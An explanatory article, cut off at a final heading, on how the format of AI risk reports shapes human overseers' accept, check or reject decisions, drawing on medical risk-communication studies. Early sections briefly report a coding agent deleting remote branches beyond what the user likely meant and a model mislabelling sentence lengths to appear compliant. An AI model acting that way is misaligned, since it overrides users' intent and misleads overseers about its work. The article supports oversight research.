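# How the presentation format of an AI system's risk reports changes human oversight decisions

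## What is an AI risk report, and what must its reader decide?

An AI risk report is any statement, by or about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, of how likely the system's output is to be wrong or harmful. It can be a single percentage beside an answer or a document of more than fifty pages. The overseer is the person who reads the report and decides what to do with the output, such as a doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis or a programmer asked to approve a coding assistant's command. A report can present the same risk in different formats, such as a percentage, a count of cases, a word or a picture. The question is whether the choice of format changes what overseers decide, and whether it helps them tell sound output from faulty output. Understanding a number, feeling a risk and deciding well are separate, so a reader can repeat "7%" correctly, feel no alarm, and accept an answer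 that deserved a second look.

### Kinds of risk report

The simplest kind of risk report is a confidence score. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach one to an answer if the user asks. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example "I'm 70% sure", alongside the hedge "I'm not sure", which conveys doubt without a number. Steyvers and Peters describe the models as reluctant to express uncertainty, possibly because developers tune them to human preferences and people prefer answers that sound sure. The models therefore hedge less often than they should, and a reader may take the absence of a hedge as a sign of safety.

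Warnings on proposed actions have become common with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, asks the user to confirm high-impact actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a separate line of work on a software project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A warning about this command has to show the overseer that the deletion is irreversible and which copies it affects.

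A report can also come after the work. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a model to write a second text after its answer, listing the instructions it received, whether it met each one, and any doubts. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model tagged its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" regardless of their actual length, and its confession marked that instruction "did not comply". Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in 4.4% of cases on average. The confession in the letter example gives a verdict on each instruction but no probability, so the overseer has to estimate one.

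Finally, developers assess whole systems. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would, through its own actions, contribute to a later catastrophe, and called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". By August the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk (misalignment means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can tell from these labels that the estimate rose, but not whether it doubled or grew twentyfold.

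### What the overseer can do

An overseer faced with any of these can accept the output, check it, reject it, or escalate, which means passing the decision to someone with more knowledge or authority. Software often offers fewer options. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user approve, edit or reject an action, while the coding agent Devin lets the user attach comments to an approval. Escalation is also an option in medicine. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* lists referral to a higher level of care among the decisions that depend on a probability.

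In practice, people often approve an AI agent's actions without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people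 may well be more careful in their own work. But the refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, and low stakes don't explain that decline because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer such prompts. Their decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. How closely they looked depended on trust, time pressure and the consequences of a mistake, so they were informally weighing the effort of checking an action against the risk of leaving it unchecked.

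### When a check is worth its cost

That weighing has an exact form. Let *p* be the probability that the output is faulty, *c* the cost of a check, and *L* the loss if a fault gets through. Accepting costs *pL* on average. Checking costs *c*, and if the check catches the fault there is no further loss. The overseer should therefore check when *pL* > *c*, which is to say when

*p* > *c*/*L*.

Weather forecasters have long used this rule for people deciding whether to pay for protection before a storm. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on forecasting the weather with machine learning, traces the underlying model to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Suppose a check takes one minute and a missed fault wastes fifty. Then *c* = 1, *L* = 50, and the threshold is 2%. At a 7% risk, accepting without a check wastes three and a half minutes on average, while checking takes one.

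The overseer acts on the probability as they perceive it, so a report's format changes their decision only if it moves that perceived probability across the threshold for checking. Suppose a report correctly gives a risk of 3%, but one format makes it feel like about 1% and another like about 4%. The first reader accepts and the second checks, despite having the same facts, and the first loses half a minute per case by accepting. If the true risk is 40% and a format makes it feel like 30%, the impression shifts by far more, but the reader still checks.

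The simple rule overstates the value of a check because it assumes the check catches every fault. If a check catches only half the faults, it saves half as much, and the threshold doubles to 4%. For an overseer who caught faults as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, a one-minute check would not be worthwhile until the risk reached nearly 15%.

An overseer who can also reject an output needs a second threshold. In medicine, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer proposed a single threshold in 1975, the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. For cases where a further test is available, they later replaced it with two, which divide patients into those to leave alone, those to test and those to treat at once. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains the method. To apply it to oversight, suppose the overseer needs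 ten minutes to do the work by hand, either after rejecting the output outright or after finding a fault on checking. If *p* is the risk of a fault, the expected loss of time is 50*p* minutes for accepting, 1 + 10*p* for checking and 10 for rejecting. Accepting loses the least time up to a risk of 2.5%, checking from there to 90%, and rejecting above that.

We should not expect people to know such numbers offhand. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report calculated treatment thresholds of around 2% to 3%, but most physicians say they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20% to 50%. Regret may explain part of the gap. Doctors seem to mind a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than a death that results from withholding treatment, and in one study they reviewed, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. An overseer's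 acceptance threshold, the level of perceived risk at which they actually stop accepting, can also be far from *c*/*L*.

### Format, content and calibration

The content of a report is the size of the risk, and the format is how the report expresses it. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) reports an experiment on skin cancer screening that varied the two separately. Laypeople judged photographs of skin marks with the help of an AI system. One group saw no confidence score, another saw the system's raw score, a third saw a score that the researchers had corrected to match the system's record, and a fourth saw the corrected score as a frequency. Correcting the score changed the content because it changed the number, while showing the corrected score as a frequency changed only the format.

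A fair comparison of formats has to fix the AI's estimate first and then translate it into the second format, because asking the AI again in that format can change its answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it had to answer in words and in 80% when it had to pick a number on a scale.

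The quality of the estimate depends on its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be right are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer systems have since overtaken. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, so the models in effect reported a 12% chance of error when the actual rate was 21%. The gap was wider on the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year. The models gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being right, but were right 9.6% of the time. On easy questions they tended to be underconfident.

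No presentation format can correct a miscalibrated risk estimate. Suppose a system reports a 1% risk of error on each of 100 answers, and seven turn out to be wrong. An overseer with a 2% threshold accepts all of them and loses 350 minutes, when checking everything would have taken 100. A careful reader would lose the same time whether the risk was shown as "1%", "1 in 100", "99% correct" or a picture with one coloured square out of a hundred. A format that made 1% feel like 7% would help here by luck, but would waste the overseer's time wherever the estimate was sound. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), which applies the cost-loss rule to winter roads, accordingly states the rule for a perfectly calibrated forecast.

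Good calibration is not enough either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system could attach its overall accuracy to every answer. If 93% of its answers are right, reporting 93% confidence in each one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the overseer tell right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination.

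Such a report only repeats the base rate, which is the frequency of failures across all cases, regardless of any warning. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) describes how a user without a forecast compares the base rate with *c*/*L*. At a base rate of 7% and a threshold of 2%, the overseer checks all 100 answers, which takes 100 minutes. A more informative report might sort them into 60 answers with a 1% risk and 40 with a 16% risk, still with seven expected errors in total. The overseer then checks the 40 and accepts the 60, and the expected time lost drops to 70 minutes, with 40 spent on checks and 30 expected from missed errors.

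A probability also needs a reference class, the group of cases it is about. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes doctors telling patients that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a "30-50% chance" of a sexual problem. The doctors meant that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients who take it will have such a problem, but some patients may think it means trouble in 30% of their own sexual encounters. "A 7% chance of error" from an AI system could likewise mean that 7 in 100 answers of this kind are wrong, or that 7% of the statements in this one answer are.

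### One risk in every format

Suppose that an AI system gets 70 of every 1,000 answers of a certain kind wrong. An overseer could meet that fact in any of these forms:

| Format | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 7% of answers like this one are wrong. |
| Rate per 100 | 7 in 100 answers like this one are wrong. |
| 1-in-X format | About 1 in 14 answers like this one is wrong. |
| Natural frequencies | Of 1,000 answers, 70 are wrong, and 56 of those carry a warning. Of the 930 right answers, 93 carry a warning too. |
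| Verbal label | This answer is unlikely to be wrong. |
| Icon array | A grid of 100 squares, 7 of them coloured |
| Bar chart | A bar filled to 7% of its length |
| Range | Between 5% and 10% of answers like this one are wrong. |
| Framing by the bad side | 7% of answers like this one are wrong. |
| Framing by the good side | 93% of answers like this one are right. |

Drawn out, the icon array looks like this:

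```
■■■■■■■□□□□□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□□
```

Some of these rows change the content slightly as well as the format. "Unlikely" could describe a risk of 3% or 7%, the range shows how uncertain the estimate is, and the natural frequencies add information about how the warnings perform.

### Why the evidence comes mainly from medicine

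Few experiments have compared several of these formats among people who oversee AI. Medical researchers have compared them for decades, because doctors must explain the chances of benefit and harm to patients, who then have to choose. Much of this work concerns patient decision aids, which are leaflets or web pages that describe the options for treatment or screening and the likely outcomes of each. Researchers can show the same risk in different formats to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers, which isolates the effect of the format better than observing overseers at work can.

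The primer by Trevena and colleagues draws on this literature, including a review of 86 trials of decision aids by the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that pools medical evidence. In the 16 trials that measured the effect of including numerical chances, patients who received the numbers were 1.7 times as likely to judge the risks accurately as patients who did not (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). This result concerns understanding, and a patient who understands a risk correctly may still choose badly.

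## How can we tell whether a format improves oversight?

The Cochrane reviewers counted how many patients judged a risk accurately. Other researchers ask people how large a risk seems, how much it worries them, whether they trust the report, or what they would do next. A format can look better or worse depending on which of these a study measures.

### From reading a number to acting on it

Take the report "7 in 100 answers like this one are wrong". An experimenter could test its effect in at least seven ways.

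| Measure | What the experimenter asks or records |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | How many answers in 100 are wrong? |
| Perceived probability | How large does the risk seem, from 1 to 10? |
| Worry | How concerned are you about using this answer? |
| Trust | How credible is this report? |
| Preference | How much do you like this way of showing the risk? |
| Intention | Would you check this answer before using it? |
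| Decision | Whether the reader actually checks it |

Comprehension covers several skills. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between finding a number on the page, remembering it later, picking the larger of two risks, placing a risk in a category such as "elevated", and calculating with a number. A reader who can copy "7%" off the screen may still be unable to work out how many errors to expect in 300 answers.

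Confidence and accuracy can also change independently. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to infer a missing panel. Participants answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing an AI system's answer and again after seeing an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. A researcher who measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanation helped and missed the improvement from seeing the AI's answer.

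Trust is a similarly poor guide to behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as something a person does, and point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust much. Intentions are closer to decisions, but people who say they would check something may not do so, because checking takes time. Some studies still measure only intentions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a graphical display as support for industrial tasks, measures participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later decisions.

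### What the medical experiments measured

The largest survey of this evidence is the Making Numbers Meaningful project, a systematic review of experiments on how to present health numbers. It covers 316 articles on probabilities published up to 2020. Every experiment compared at least two formats that carried the same information.

*How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) describes how the reviewers sorted results by what the reader had to do with the number, which formats were compared, and which outcome was measured. In its example, a study presents treatment risks as percentages, icon arrays or bar charts, and measures what people recall, whether they can spot the best treatment, and which one they choose. Comparing each pair of formats on each outcome gives nine separate findings. The reader's task matters because judging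 one probability is different from judging the gap between two, following a risk over time, or combining several risks. An overseer who asks "how likely is this answer to be wrong?" has a different task from one who asks "how much safer is the new model?", and may need a different format.

Two expert reviewers then rated the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, considering factors such as sample size, statistical methods and whether the comparison was fair. Findings rated 4 or lower did not count towards the conclusions. The team called the evidence on a question strong if at least two findings agreed closely and at least one of them was highly credible (7 or above). They called it moderate or weak if the findings agreed less or were less credible, and insufficient if the findings pointed in opposite directions. These grades express how sure we can be that an effect exists, so even a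 small effect can have a strong grade.

The experiments provide much more evidence about impressions than about decisions. For tasks involving a single probability, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, list 282 findings on perceived probability or feelings, but only 67 on intentions or behaviour and 16 on trust. They found that researchers had studied behaviour less often and with mixed results, so the evidence that formats change behaviour is much weaker than the evidence that they change perceptions. They do not conclude that perception and behaviour are unconnected.

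They also note that there is no "gold standard" for how large a risk should seem. This limits what we can learn about oversight from the 282 findings. If one format makes a 7% risk seem larger than another does, we cannot say which impression is better until we know how much harm a missed error would cause.

The review also excluded professional audiences and any information unrelated to health. *Reflecting on the Universal Meaning of Numbers in Health and Risk Communication* (Schapira, 2025) lists the participants, who included patients, university students, and members of jury pools and online panels. Many overseers of AI are doctors or programmers working in their own field, and the review has no evidence about readers like them.

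Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker argue that no format is best for every outcome, using risk factors as an example. Suppose a habit raises someone's risk from 1% to 2%. Telling people that the habit doubles their risk has more effect on what they intend to do, while giving them the two percentages helps them calculate correctly. A designer therefore has to decide which outcome matters before choosing a format.

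### Measuring reliance on AI

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. This measure is crude because a person and an AI that are both usually right will agree most of the time even if they work independently. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. They kept 22 of 729 search results, excluding studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and 20 of those 22 studies used novices.

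Switching is the share of cases in which people drop their own answer for the AI's. To measure it, the experimenter has to record each person's answer before they see the AI's output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that experimenters can't infer anything about reliance when the two answers already match. To tell whether switching was wise, the experimenter also has to know which AI answers were right.

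Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses a narrower definition of over-reliance that counts only people who were right at first and then switched to a wrong AI answer. This isolates the harm the AI did, but it leaves out people who accept a wrong answer without first forming their own, as many overseers do.

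Cohen and colleagues count a recovery only when a person rejects a wrong AI answer and then finds the correct one, which is more demanding than rejection alone. In a second puzzle experiment, people who saw an AI-written explanation agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. On logic questions from a law school admission test, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Agreement with correct answers was similar in the two tasks, so measuring only that agreement would have missed the large difference in how often people recovered from errors.

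Counting how often readers accept wrong answers and reject right ones can still mislead. Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases, and readers accept 14 of its 15 wrong answers and reject 11 of its 85 right ones. They make 25 mistakes, most of them by accepting wrong answers, which looks like over-reliance. Yet they would have made only 15 mistakes if they had accepted everything. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identify this contradiction in published experiments. They propose looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and comparing how often people side with the AI with how often a fully rational person would. By that definition, the readers in the example could be relying on the AI too little. Their larger problem is that they choose badly which answers to reject, since 11 of the 12 they rejected were right.

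### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A format can change how many outputs people reject and which ones. Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and people see its risk reports in one of two formats.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| Right outputs rejected (of 80) | 8 (10%) | 24 (30%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 | 6 |
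| *d′* | 1.03 | 1.05 |

Format B looks like a clear improvement if we count only accepted errors, which fall by half. But its readers also reject three times as many right outputs. To tell better judgement from greater wariness, psychologists use a measure from signal detection theory called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong outputs rejected) − *z*(share of right outputs rejected).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The underlying model assumes that readers feel some suspicion about each output, that the amount varies from case to case, and that it is higher on average for wrong outputs. The distance between the averages for wrong and right outputs is *d′*, and a value of 0 means that readers cannot tell the two apart. For format A, *d′* is −0.25 − (−1.28)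 = 1.03, and for format B it is 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05. Format B therefore makes readers more suspicious overall but hardly improves their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

The difference is in the acceptance threshold. We can estimate it from the same figures if we assume that readers' suspicion reflects the real odds. Under format B, a reader about to reject an output has a level of suspicion equally likely for a right and a wrong output, so the chance of a fault is just the base rate, 20%. Under format A, the level of suspicion needed for a rejection is 2.2 times as likely for a wrong output as for a right one. That raises the odds of a fault from 20:80 to 44:80, a chance of about 35%.

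Which threshold is better depends on how much harm an accepted error does compared with a rejection. Count each rejection as 1 unit of harm. If an accepted error counts as 50, format A totals 16 + 12 × 50 = 616 and format B totals 38 + 6 × 50 = 338, so B is much better. If an accepted error counts as only 2, A totals 40 and B totals 50, so A is better. The totals are equal when an accepted error counts as about 3.7. A company could therefore prefer B for a system that issues refunds and A for one that suggests headlines, although readers are about equally discerning with both.

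The best threshold also depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate at the task. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who form their own answer before deciding whether to take the AI's. A general readiness to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate, but can worsen them when the person is.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows why researchers need to report rejections of right and wrong output separately. In its experiment, an AI system placed puzzle pieces according to a person's instructions, and 210 participants read recorded exchanges and chose whether to accept each placement. One group saw the AI's original message, and a second saw the same message with a precise description of the piece. Two more groups also saw an expression of doubt on some placements. For one group, the researchers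 used their knowledge of the right answers to put the doubt only on wrong placements, and for the other, they put it wherever the model's own estimates showed high uncertainty. The last column below shows *d′* calculated from the average acceptance rates.

| What participants saw | How confident the AI seemed (0–100) | Wrong placements not accepted | Right placements not accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
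| Original message | 85.5 | 21.7% | 21.0% | 0.02 |
| With description | 85.7 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 0.61 |
| With description, doubt placed by the researchers | 58.5 | 63.6% | 26.3% | 0.98 |
| With description, doubt placed by the model's estimates | 56.6 | 49.8% | 39.9% | 0.25 |

Well-placed and misplaced doubt made the AI seem less confident by almost the same amount, but only well-placed doubt helped people pick out the errors. The description also helped, without changing how confident the AI seemed. Measuring only apparent confidence would therefore have missed the description's benefit and scored the two kinds of doubt about the same. Both doubt groups saw the same wording, so the difference between them comes from the content of the reports, not their format. Participants said what they would do instead of acting in a live task, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

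### What a sound experiment needs

An experiment can isolate the effect of format only if every group receives equivalent information. In Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle experiment, the recovery rate was 37.5% among people who saw the AI's probabilities for each possible answer and 16.2% among those who saw a written explanation. The difference across groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to format, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities came from another system, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot.

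Researchers also need enough AI errors to measure how people handle them. Each participant in that experiment saw four wrong answers. Someone who rejects all four has a rejection rate of 100%, which makes *z* infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of wrong answers before calculating the rate. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction when measuring whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction turns four out of four into 90% and three out of four into 70%, so accepting a single wrong answer lowers *d′* by about 0.76. Even with the 20 wrong outputs in the A/B example, one reader's *d′* has a margin of error of roughly 0.65 either way. Researchers can reduce it by averaging over many readers.

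Including more errors lets a test use fewer outputs, but it makes the task unrealistic. The AI was wrong in 40% of cases in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues that compared kinds of support, and in about 64% of cases in the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues. Readers who see errors that often have good reason to reject freely, so their acceptance threshold is weak evidence of how people behave when their system fails 7% of the time. At a 7% error rate, though, a reader has to judge nearly 290 outputs to see 20 errors. Long sessions are worth running for some questions, because Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and a short test full of errors would not detect such a decline.

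A comparison of two formats should include a third group that sees the AI's output with no risk report. Without that group, an experimenter may find that one format beats another but miss that both are worse than no report. Poelitz and colleagues used their original-message group for this purpose. Cohen and colleagues had one group that saw only the AI's answer and, in the puzzle experiment, another that had no AI help. People without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with any kind of AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The kinds of support did not differ significantly, so nearly all of the benefit came from the AI's answer.

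Finally, the results need a reference point, because the better of two formats can still be poor. In the A/B example with errors costing 50, format B's total of 338 is lower than format A's 616, but rejecting all 100 outputs would cost only 100. Guo and colleagues suggest two reference points. The baseline is the best result someone could get by making the same decision in every case. The benchmark is the result a perfectly rational person would get with the same information as the participants. The difference between the two is the most that the information can improve the result.

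In the earlier example of 60 answers with a 1% risk and 40 with a 16% risk, the baseline is 100 minutes (check everything) and the benchmark is 70 (check only the riskier 40), so no format of that report can save more than 30 minutes. A reader who checks all 100 answers loses those 30 minutes by being too cautious. Another reader might check the right number, 40, but choose 30 from the riskier group and 10 from the safer one. This reader loses 145 minutes on average, and the 75 minutes above the benchmark come entirely from choosing the wrong answers to check. Guo and colleagues separate these two kinds of loss because they call for different remedies. A format that makes people less cautious would help the first reader, while the second needs one that makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

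## Do people decide differently on "7 in 100" than on "7%"?

Replacing "7%" with "7 in 100" in a risk report changes the wording but not the risk. Most readers think the risk is equally large either way, but they may not act the same way. The clearest evidence of a difference in action comes from psychiatrists and psychologists judging whether a patient should leave hospital.

### How large the risk seems

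Members of the public seem to see a rate per 100 and the matching percentage as the same size. Ancker and colleagues found five credible comparisons of the two, none with a significant difference in perceived probability, and they grade this evidence as strong. In a sixth, people judged risks to be smaller when shown as rates than as percentages, but the rates were in running text and the percentages in a table, so the layout may explain the difference. None of these experiments measured worry. Only two findings cover intentions and behaviour, and the reviewers call that evidence insufficient.

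Neither format is clearly easier to understand. In one highly credible experiment that Ancker and colleagues describe, people picked out percentages from a table of drug facts more reliably than rates. Two weaker experiments contradicted each other, one favouring rates and the other percentages.

The 1-in-X format does change how large a risk seems. In 16 of 22 findings, people saw a risk as larger, or felt more concerned about it, when they read it as 1 in X than in another numerical format. Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence as strong. They grade the evidence on intentions as moderate, based on three findings. The 1-in-X format had more influence on what people meant to do in two highly credible findings and made no difference in the third.

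An overseer who reads "about 1 in 14 answers like this one is wrong" may therefore check more often than one who reads "7 in 100". If every warning uses the 1-in-X format, overseers will probably be more cautious overall, which is useful only if they were checking too little. Mixing formats could do more damage. Suppose two commands would cause equal harm if they went wrong, and the overseer has time to check only one. The warning on the first gives a risk of 1 in 20, and the warning on the second gives 6%. The first risk is smaller, at 5%, but it may well seem larger, and the overseer would then check the wrong command.

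The 1-in-X format is also coarse. With whole numbers, it has no value between 1 in 3 (33%) and 1 in 2 (50%), so an error rate of 40% has to be written as an awkward "1 in 2.5". Risks are hard to compare in this format because each has its own denominator. Most readers can see that 7 in 100 exceeds 4 in 100 by 3 in 100, but few could quickly say how far 1 in 14 exceeds 1 in 25.

Rates with round denominators are also harder to compare when the denominators differ. If a report lists errors in 7 of 100 file edits and 30 of 1,000 deletions, the deletions have more errors but a lower error rate. Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match. Evidence conflicts on whether a larger denominator changes how big a single risk seems.

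Software can easily print "7.143%", but in a large experiment included in the review, people remembered whole percentages best, and recall fell with each added decimal place, up to three. The extra digits also made the risk seem larger, though the effect did not grow consistently with the number of digits, and people trusted percentages most when they had at most one decimal place. These last two results come from one experiment, so Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for them as weak. The added precision is also usually spurious. An error rate of 7% measured on 1,000 answers has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way.

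### Clinicians deciding on a discharge

Some professionals, unlike the public, respond differently to percentages and rates. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, surveyed forensic psychiatrists and psychologists, who assess whether people with mental disorders are dangerous. For one question, they had to imagine supervising a mental health facility and receiving a report from a psychologist they respected. The report was about a Mr James Jones, who had been a patient there for several weeks.

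As Peters (2020) reports in *Affect and Deliberation*, clinicians read either that patients similar to Mr Jones had a 20% probability of committing an act of violence in the first months after discharge, or that 20 of every 100 patients similar to him would commit one. Of the clinicians who read the percentage, 21.3% would have kept him in hospital, compared with 40.6% of those who read the count.

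This is close to the position of someone who oversees an AI system, because a professional has to approve or refuse an action based on someone else's estimate. Changing the format nearly doubled the refusals, although the risk was the same and both versions named the same reference class.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because Mr Jones was fictional and many of the clinicians who received questionnaires did not answer. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998* (Slovic and Monahan, 2013) reports response rates of 28%, 42.6% and 46.6% for the project's three surveys. Those who replied may not be typical of their profession, though that would not easily explain why answers differed between two versions of the same question.

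We also can't tell which group decided better. Assuming a longer stay would prevent the violence, the cost-loss rule supports keeping a patient with a 20% risk only if the violence would do more than five times the harm of the longer stay. The comparison involved one patient at one level of risk, so it can show a shift in the acceptance threshold but not a change in discrimination.

Format also affected clinicians' own estimates. When Slovic and colleagues asked them how likely a patient was to harm someone, their answers were lower on average on a frequency scale than on a probability scale. But at any given likelihood, clinicians judged the patient to be a higher risk if the figure came from a frequency scale. Their estimates were also lower when the response scale had finer steps among the small probabilities, and teaching them how to make such judgements did not remove that effect.

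These results suggest that format can affect the people who fill in a written assessment of an AI system as well as those who read it. If a company switched both its form and its published report from percentages to counts, its assessors might write down smaller numbers, but its readers might find each number more alarming. Readers' decisions could then become more cautious or less cautious.

### Why a count might alarm people more

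Slovic and colleagues attributed the difference to frightening images. A percentage describes a property of Mr Jones, whereas a count describes a group of people, some of whom attack someone. Peters lists thoughts that clinicians wrote down before answering. Those for a risk of "10%" included "Very few people are violent" and "Probably won't hurt anyone, though", while those for "1 out of 10" included "He could be the 1 out of 10" and "Some guy going crazy and killing people".

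These remarks support the explanation, but they fit the 1-in-X format better than they fit rates per 100. "1 out of 10" picks out a single person, whom readers can easily imagine as Mr Jones, while "20 of every 100" describes a crowd. Imagining an individual may therefore help explain why the 1-in-X format reliably raises perceived risk among the public and rates per 100 do not.

Another proposed mechanism is that readers focus on the numerator and neglect the denominator. Ancker and colleagues describe a well-known pair of experiments in which a larger numerator affected people's feelings more than a change in the denominator did, although other experiments found no such pattern. This mechanism could explain why "20 in 100" worries people, but it cannot explain the 1-in-X effect, because a reader who looked only at the numerator would find "1 in 14" much less worrying than "7 in 100".

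Counts such as "7 in 100 answers like this one" may also help by naming a reference class, which "7% risk of error" leaves out. A designer can get the same benefit from a percentage by writing "7% of answers like this one". A missing reference class cannot explain the difference in the clinicians' decisions, because both versions of the question about Mr Jones referred to patients similar to him.

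A follow-up study, *Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002), tested the imagery explanation more directly by surveying 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. If counts work by bringing violence to mind, a vivid description of the violence should have a similar effect. Both the frequency format and the vivid description made decisions more cautious, but only among clinicians who worked in forensic facilities. This fits the imagery explanation, but the effect was narrower than the earlier study suggested, and it may depend on whether readers have experiences that supply the images. If so, a programmer who has once lost a production database might react more strongly to "7 in 100 such commands delete the wrong files" than a colleague who hasn't, but none of these studies tested programmers.

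When an outcome is vivid, people may also stop paying attention to how likely it is. Peters describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay for a 1% or a 100% chance of winning $200, or of meeting and kissing their favourite film star. The amount they would pay for the kiss depended little on the chance of getting it. A format that makes a failure easy to picture could similarly leave an overseer about as worried by a 2% risk as by a 10% risk. The overseer would be more cautious but worse at deciding which outputs to check.

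These results and the finding that percentages and rates seem equally large can both hold, because people can give the same estimate and still choose differently. The experiments on the public measured perceived probability but not feelings, through which the proposed mechanism works. *The Format in Which Uncertainty Information Is Presented Affects Decision Biases* (2007) reports a computer task in which participants chose between gambles. Some problems gave the chances as percentages, such as 80%, and others as frequencies, such as 16/20. The format affected participants' choices but not their percentage estimates of the likelihoods.

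However, percentages weakened one violation of the standard rules of rational choice and strengthened another, so neither format made people more rational overall. Percentages weakened the common-ratio effect, in which people who prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one change their minds when both chances shrink to a quarter of their size. They also strengthened the common-consequence effect, in which people change their preference after the experimenter adds the same outcome to both options.

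### Confidence scores as percentages and as frequencies

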